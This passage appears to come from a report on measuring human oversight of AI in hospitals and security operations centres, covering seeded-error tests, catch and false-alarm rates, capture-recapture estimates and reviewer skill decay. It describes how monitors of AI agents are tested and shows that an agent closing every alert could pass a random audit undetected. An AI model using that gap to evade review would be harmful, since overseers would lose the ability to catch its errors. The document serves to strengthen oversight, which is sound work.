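Releasing the change gradually limits the harm from any error the tests missed. A faulty rule that reaches 1% of mailboxes for one day does about 1/750 as much harm as the same rule in every mailbox for seven and a half days, roughly the length of the February incident. But 1% of mailboxes also produce only about 1% of the complaints, so the team has to look for errors instead of waiting for users to report them. After the February fault, Microsoft said it was reviewing how it introduces URL rules.

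Changes to medical AI may also need a regulator's permission. The FDA explains in a letter to the maker of an AI triage device that the company must review and approve design changes internally, whether or not they need new clearance. Manufacturers regularly seek clearance for changes to devices already on sale. Innolitics, a consultancy, counted 12 clearances of AI devices in one quarter of 2026 through the Special 510(k), a shorter route for changes to a company's own device. One was for an update to a mammography product.

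A company that expects to keep improving its model can ask for permission in advance. US law allows the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan has three parts:

- a description of the changes that the manufacturer intends to make;
- a protocol for making them, including the data, the tests, the results that a new version must achieve and how it will reach users;
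- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the protocol controls the risks.

The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol. A change outside the plan goes through the normal process. Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, changes that the provider planned and assessed at the outset do not count as a substantial modification.

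Suppose a plan allows a manufacturer to retrain its lung cancer detection software twice a year on images from new scanners. The manufacturer may release a new version only if its sensitivity on a locked set of 2,000 scans falls by no more than one percentage point. If only 100 of those scans show cancer, one percentage point is just one more missed cancer, so luck could decide whether the new version passes. A regulator should ask how many cancers the test set contains and whether it has enough from each type of scanner.

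A retraining plan would not have prevented the Emano Flow fault, because an app update changed the recordings, not the model. A better defense would be for the developer to keep a small library of recordings with known flow rates, play them through the complete app after every update, and compare the app's estimates with the known values. This could have revealed the bias before the update reached a patient.

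Hospitals also need to know when a new version arrives, even if the regulator approved the change years earlier. A radiologist who has learned that a tool misses small tumors near the heart will look there carefully. If an update fixes that problem but the tool starts missing tumors near the collarbone, the radiologist will still be focusing on the wrong place.

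## Testing whether the loop works

The easiest figure to collect about human review is the override rate, the share of AI outputs that reviewers reject or change, because software can log every change. It says little about how good the review is. A low rate can mean that the AI is rarely wrong or that the reviewers are not paying attention. These three invented hospitals each review 1,000 outputs and have an override rate of 4%:

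| | Wrong AI outputs | Errors caught | Right outputs wrongly overturned | Wrong results after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 50 | 40 | 0 | 10 |
| Hospital B | 200 | 40 | 0 | 160 |
| Hospital C | 10 | 1 | 39 | 48 |

Hospital A has good reviewers, and Hospital B has a poor tool and reviewers who miss most of its errors. At Hospital C, review does more harm than good. The override rate, in the notation of the earlier cost rule, is $pd + (1-p)f$, and many combinations of $p$, $d$ and $f$ give the same rate.

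A high rate is just as hard to interpret. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* (Naye, Ouellet and colleagues, 2026) cites override rates of 50% to 73% for medication alerts. Clinicians may be ignoring good warnings, or the alerts may be mostly pointless. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends considering correction rates together with the reasons for rejection, review time and a close reading of individual cases.

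### Five better measures

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors caught | Planted errors caught, divided by errors planted | The planted errors may be easier to see than real ones |
| Right outputs wrongly overturned | Right outputs rejected or made wrong, divided by right outputs reviewed | Harmless changes of wording can inflate it |
| Time from error to correction | From the first wrong output to the moment someone puts its effects right | Errors that nobody finds are left out |
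| Time from report to fix | From the first report to the system correction | A quick fix can follow a very late report |
| Recurrence | Repeats after the fix, divided by later cases that could have triggered the error | Zero repeats means little if there were few such cases |

A fault can last much longer than the time between the first report and the fix. The Emano Flow app recorded sound in the wrong format for 68 days before corrected software came out. If a company fixed such a fault within two days of the first complaint, its time from report to fix would look excellent, even though patients' results had been wrong for more than two months.

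Splitting the time between an AI's action and the remedy into stages shows where to spend money. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), a paper on the companies that build the most advanced AI, proposes three stages: from an AI agent's action to an automated flag, from the flag to human review, and from review to the remedy. If these stages take a security team five minutes, 25 hours and one hour, the team needs more analysts, and a faster detector would hardly help.

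Any measure of how quickly errors are fixed has to include reports that are still open. Suppose a hospital receives ten reports, fixes six within a week and still has four open after two months. An average over the six closed reports would be a week at most and would leave out the four longest delays.

Some errors can't be timed until the truth is known. For the Epic Sepsis Model, *Validation is not enough* gives a typical delay of days to weeks before coding or a chart review establishes whether a patient had sepsis. Until then, a hospital can watch for missing data and for changes in how often the alert fires or how quickly staff respond. These signs can show that something has changed, but not whether a particular alert was wrong.

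An error may not recur for a while by chance, even if the fix did nothing. For example, the invented tool wrongly expanded "MS" in 3 of 46 notes. At that rate, there is a 26% chance of seeing no errors in the first 20 notes with "MS" after the fix. With 46 such notes, the chance is below 5%.

### Planting errors

Seeded errors are known errors that a team places among real outputs to see whether reviewers catch them. They measure $d$ directly, because the team knows how many errors there were. A hospital could run such a test as follows:

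1. Take outputs that two experts have confirmed as right, and alter some of them. Double a dose, delete an allergy, or change "null demyelination" to "demyelination".
2. Leave the others unaltered, to measure how often reviewers overturn right outputs.
3. Mix both kinds into the normal queue in small numbers. Tell staff that tests take place, but not when.
4. Have the software stop each altered output before it can reach a patient's record, and show the reviewer the answer straight after the decision.
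5. Score each kind of error separately, because reviewers may catch most errors of one kind and few of another, as they did in the discharge-summary trial.

A SOC can do the same by replaying the logs of an old attack with an AI verdict of "harmless" attached.

Small tests give imprecise estimates. If reviewers catch 21 of 50 seeded errors, the catch rate is 42%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 29% to 56%. In the earlier cost example, that range means the average error cost at which review breaks even is between about €160 and €300.

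The catch rate also needs the false-alarm rate beside it, because reviewers can catch more errors simply by rejecting more of everything. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, give a numerical illustration. Reviewers who wrongly reject 5% of good work catch 21.5% of errors. If they become more suspicious and reject 20% of good work, they catch 50.6%, with no gain in skill. Signal detection theory separates skill from suspicion with the formula

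$$\text{skill} = z(\text{catch rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

Here $z$ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. The more cautious reviewers score −0.789 − (−1.645) and the more suspicious ones score 0.015 − (−0.842), both about 0.86. A team that trains its reviewers should check that the training has raised this score, and not only the catch rate.

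Asking reviewers how confident they are can't replace measuring how many errors they find. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw an AI agent that wrote software. They ran tests and inspected the output, but didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. A log of their clicks and time would have recorded this activity without showing whether they found the defects. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although the share of defects they found varied widely.

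When an AI monitor checks outputs before a person does, the test has to cover both. If the monitor flags 90% of planted errors and people catch 60% of those flagged, together they catch 54%. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for safety, has planted failures to test automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers behind those monitors.

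### Sampling what reviewers accepted

Seeded errors only show how people handle the kinds of errors someone thought to plant. To find other kinds of errors, a team needs a second person to check a random sample of accepted or closed outputs without seeing the earlier verdict.

Suppose a SOC samples 300 closed alerts and finds no missed attacks. If a share $m$ of all closed alerts were attacks, the chance of finding none would be $(1-m)^{300}$. That chance falls to 5% when $m$ is about 1%, so the result is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 1% at 95% confidence. If the SOC closes 10,000 alerts a day, it could be missing up to about 100 attacks a day. When a sample contains no misses, the upper limit at 95% confidence is approximately 3 divided by the sample size.

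| Closed alerts checked, all harmless | Highest likely miss rate | Missed attacks per day, at most | Analysts' time at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 | 50 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 500 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 | 5,000 hours |

These limits assume that the reviewer recognizes every attack in the sample. If the reviewer recognizes only 42% of attacks and finds none in a sample of 300, the miss rate could still be as high as about 2.4%, or roughly 240 missed attacks a day.

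A random sample is nearly useless for finding missed attacks when attacks are rare. At the large SOC mentioned earlier, only about 0.01% of alerts were linked to true attacks, so an agent that closed every alert there would have a 97% chance of passing the 300-alert test. Such a SOC should rely mainly on seeded attacks and take extra samples from the closures most likely to be wrong, such as alerts the agent closed after its searches returned nothing. Random samples work much better for common errors, like those in AI-written notes.

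A team can spread the work by checking ten alerts a day for a month. The 1% limit then applies to the whole month, and the team could easily miss a fault that began yesterday.

Cases for review have to be selected at random, because people who choose for themselves tend to pick interesting or convenient ones. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026), which draws on 350,000 conversations between therapy patients and an AI coach, warns that ad hoc review by clinicians will probably miss important kinds of failure. It suggests asking how often people review conversations, how they select them and what happens when they find a problem. Changes to thresholds and responses are signs that the findings are being used. The paper also counts growing agreement between automated and human evaluation as a good sign, but this is less convincing, because the people may have started to defer to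 the software.

### Estimating errors that nobody reported

Comparing the errors found by two independent sources can help estimate how many errors both missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then check how many fish in a later catch are marked.

Suppose users report 40 errors in a month, an audit finds 30, and 6 are in both lists. Users had reported 6 of the 30 errors in the audit, or 20%. If they report 20% of all errors, then their 40 reports imply a total of 200:

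$$\frac{40 \times 30}{6} = 200$$

The two lists contain 64 different errors, so about 136 of the estimated 200 remain unknown. The estimated total would rise to 300 if only 4 errors were in both lists, and fall to 150 if 8 were.

The method underestimates the total when both sources find the same obvious errors. For example, a hospital might have 200 errors, of which 50 are obvious and 150 are subtle. Users report 36 obvious errors and 4 subtle ones, and the audit finds 27 obvious and 3 subtle. The lists are as long as before, but they now share about 20 errors, nearly all of them obvious. The formula gives 40 × 30 / 20 = 60, less than a third of the true number. The hospital would conclude that it had missed about 10 errors when it had missed 150.

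The estimate can also be too high. If users mostly report errors from the day shift and the audit mostly covers nights, too few errors will appear in both.

The estimate is more reliable if the auditors don't see the users' reports and if they check randomly chosen outputs, which makes the audit less likely to favor the cases that users complain about. The team can also calculate separate totals for obvious and subtle errors. In the example, this correctly gives about 50 obvious errors. For subtle errors, there would probably be no overlap between the audit and the users' reports, so the formula would give no answer and the team should say that it does not know the total.

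A random audit of known size allows a cross-check. If the auditors found their 30 errors in a random 15% of outputs, the total should again be about 200. A large difference between the two estimates would mean at least one assumption was wrong. All this requires knowing whether two records describe the same error, which is another reason for reports to identify the case and the software version.

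### What deployments measure in practice

Published studies rarely report any of these measures. Naye and colleagues reviewed AI decision support in primary care and found 11 studies that compared it with usual care or with software that did not use AI. None reported how often clinicians agreed with the AI or overrode it. Only two had a predefined method for recording harm to patients, and these methods relied mainly on side effects that patients reported. The reported malfunctions were problems such as poor images and a broken link between two pages. The search ended in June 2025 and excluded preprints, so the review provides little evidence about the newest LLM tools.

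The review *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* found that 4 of 50 studies reported override rates, which ranged from 12% to 38%.

Studies of AI scribes have focused on whether they save time. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes a trial of 8,527 patient encounters that measured documentation time and burnout but not whether the notes were accurate or complete. A randomized trial of two scribes with 238 physicians also focused mainly on efficiency. It reported occasional inaccuracies but had no systematic way to describe or resolve them.

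*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) makes a stronger claim, citing a review of 12 studies of clinical AI in which none reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight after launch. The article does not name the review, so the claim is hard to check. It also concludes that monitoring after launch was "entirely absent", which the figure does not establish, because researchers who write up the launch of a tool may not describe what the hospital does a year later.

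*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national survey in which 58.1% of US hospitals monitored AI after introducing it in 2024, though most of those did not check continuously for changes in performance. In the same survey, 47.4% did not evaluate accuracy after deployment. Hospitals probably monitor AI inconsistently and seldom publish the results, which makes it harder for them to learn from each other.

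PACS-AI is an open platform for running imaging AI in hospitals, described in *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026). Radiologists can rate any AI output as they review it, and a negative rating opens a fixed questionnaire about the reason. Each model must also have a label that includes its known failures and the date of its last revalidation. Because the questions are fixed, reported errors are easy to count, but the ratings miss any error that radiologists don't notice. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) warns that when dashboards combine such data, the totals can hide the few errors that matter clinically.

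### The judge can change the result

Every measure above depends on someone deciding which outputs were wrong. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) shows how much that choice can matter. In the study, 21 community health workers saw 660 patients at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. They wrote a care plan for each patient, received comments from an LLM and could then revise the plan. None of these plans reached the patients. A physician at the clinic examined and treated each patient independently, and later rated both versions of the plan without being told which was which.

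The researchers also offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anemia to patients with relevant symptoms. Academic physicians rated the plans for 59 patients they had never met, using the written notes and test results.

| Who or what judged | Measure | Before LLM advice | After LLM advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic physicians, 59 patients | Plans with an error | 63% | 48% |
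| Clinic physicians, same 59 patients | Plans with an error | 93% | 90% |
| Clinic physicians, 450 patients | Plans with an error | 64% | 63% |
| Laboratory tests | Treatment that did not fit the test result | 7.4% | 7.0% |

Only the first improvement was statistically significant. The clinic physicians improved slightly on some details. The share of plans that lacked a needed medicine fell by 2.5 percentage points, from 38%, but the number of useless tests rose from 8 to about 10 per 100 patients.

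Laboratory results were also mixed. After the LLM's comments, health workers dropped 30 malaria tests that would have been negative and one that would have been positive. They added 27 anemia tests and 15 urine tests, but only one of each was positive. Dropping the positive malaria test was the health worker's mistake. The LLM had advised confirming a positive test before treating, but the health worker deleted the test and kept the malaria drug.

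The academic physicians had more training, and seem to have given the LLM more credit for its advice on high blood pressure, which may not cause harm until years later. The clinic physicians had met the patients, and may have known that a more aggressive treatment would not work for them. Abaluck and colleagues can't tell which group was right. They picked the 59 patients because the clinic physicians' ratings were especially bad or had changed a lot, so the 15-point improvement doesn't apply to patients in general.

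Still, the academic reviews alone would have made the tool look like a clear success. Penda's evidence of fewer errors in Kenya also came from physicians who read records. A hospital should use laboratory results or biopsies where they exist, and have someone who saw the patient judge at least a sample of the other cases.

The users gave the most favorable assessment. After 95% of encounters, the health workers said that the LLM had helped them provide better care. They reported an LLM error in only 0.5% of the 642 encounters, so a hospital that counted only those reports would have found about three errors. Yet in a survey at the end, 10 of 18 workers agreed that the LLM had made errors. One likely reason for the low reporting rate is that the form required an explanation for every reported error.

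The study also found that the health workers hardly filtered the advice. They followed about 37% of the recommendations that would have brought their plan closer to the clinic physician's, and about 34% of those that would have taken it further away. The exact percentages are uncertain because an AI model sorted the recommendations, and AI judges often disagree with physicians.

### Keeping reviewers able to judge

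A catch rate measured this year may not hold next year, because people who work with AI every day get less practice working without it. The best-known evidence is the 2025 Polish colonoscopy study described earlier, in which doctors working without AI found fewer precancerous growths after AI came into routine use.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects the criticisms of that study. The patients in the before and after groups differed in ways that affect how many growths they have. The researchers did not report how long the doctors spent examining the colon while withdrawing the instrument, which also affects detection. The study included only 19 endoscopists. Two other measures, the number of growths found per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced growths, did not fall significantly.

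The difference between the patient groups is the most serious of these criticisms, because it could explain the whole drop without any loss of skill. The last criticism is weaker than it sounds, because a study can be too small to detect a real fall in a rarer outcome. The result is a good reason for a hospital to test its own staff, but not a reliable estimate of how much skill those staff will lose.

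*Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a prospective colonoscopy trial by Pedersen and colleagues, published in 2026, on how endoscopists with different levels of experience gain and lose skill. A hospital planning for colonoscopy should consult that trial before relying on the Polish figures. The paper also cites an experiment outside medicine, by Shen and Tamkin, in which AI help affected how well people learned a programming library. The effect depended on how they used the AI.

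Aviation has a longer record. Among 126 randomly chosen airline pilots, recent flying predicted performance on a manual landing approach better than total flight experience did. Regulators there and in nuclear power set minimum amounts of practice:

- An airline pilot needs at least three takeoffs and landings in the aircraft type within the previous 90 days.
- A US reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. Anyone who falls short has to complete 40 supervised hours before returning. Every operator also takes a yearly operating test.

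The EU's AI Act requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to competent, trained people. But Gan and Gan point out that the Act does not specify how those people stay competent once AI does the routine work.

Their model shows why a better tool can make this problem worse. In one illustration with invented numbers, an organization with a weaker AI checker detects 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails. An organization with the best checker detects 99.3% while the checker works. Human skill then adds so little that the organization stops paying for practice, which is a sensible choice on cost, but it detects only 21.5% of errors when the checker fails. A screening service that must keep running during an outage would need to set a minimum for unaided detection and pay for the practice needed to meet it.

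Diaz (2026) reports in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* that hospitals are adopting safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgment. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists measures that would serve this purpose, including making an independent judgment before seeing the AI's answer, giving written reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing, keeping the workload manageable, checking a sample of agreements, and training with cases in which the AI is known to be wrong. Writing a reason for every agreement would take a lot of time, so it makes more sense to require reasons only for a small sample.

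A hospital could also set aside some sessions each month without AI, to give doctors practice and measure how well they perform without it. But learning much from ordinary patients would take a long time, and one doctor's results would not be enough. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the Polish one, from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital would need about 820 colonoscopies without AI before the change and another 820 after it.

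Testing people on recorded cases with known answers is quicker. Twice a year, endoscopists could watch the same kind of video clips with the AI switched off and mark each growth they see. If the clips are equally difficult each time, differences between patients can't explain a fall in the score. Because people try harder in a test than on a busy afternoon, the scores would measure the skill doctors still have. Errors deliberately planted in the normal queue would show how well they use it in everyday work.
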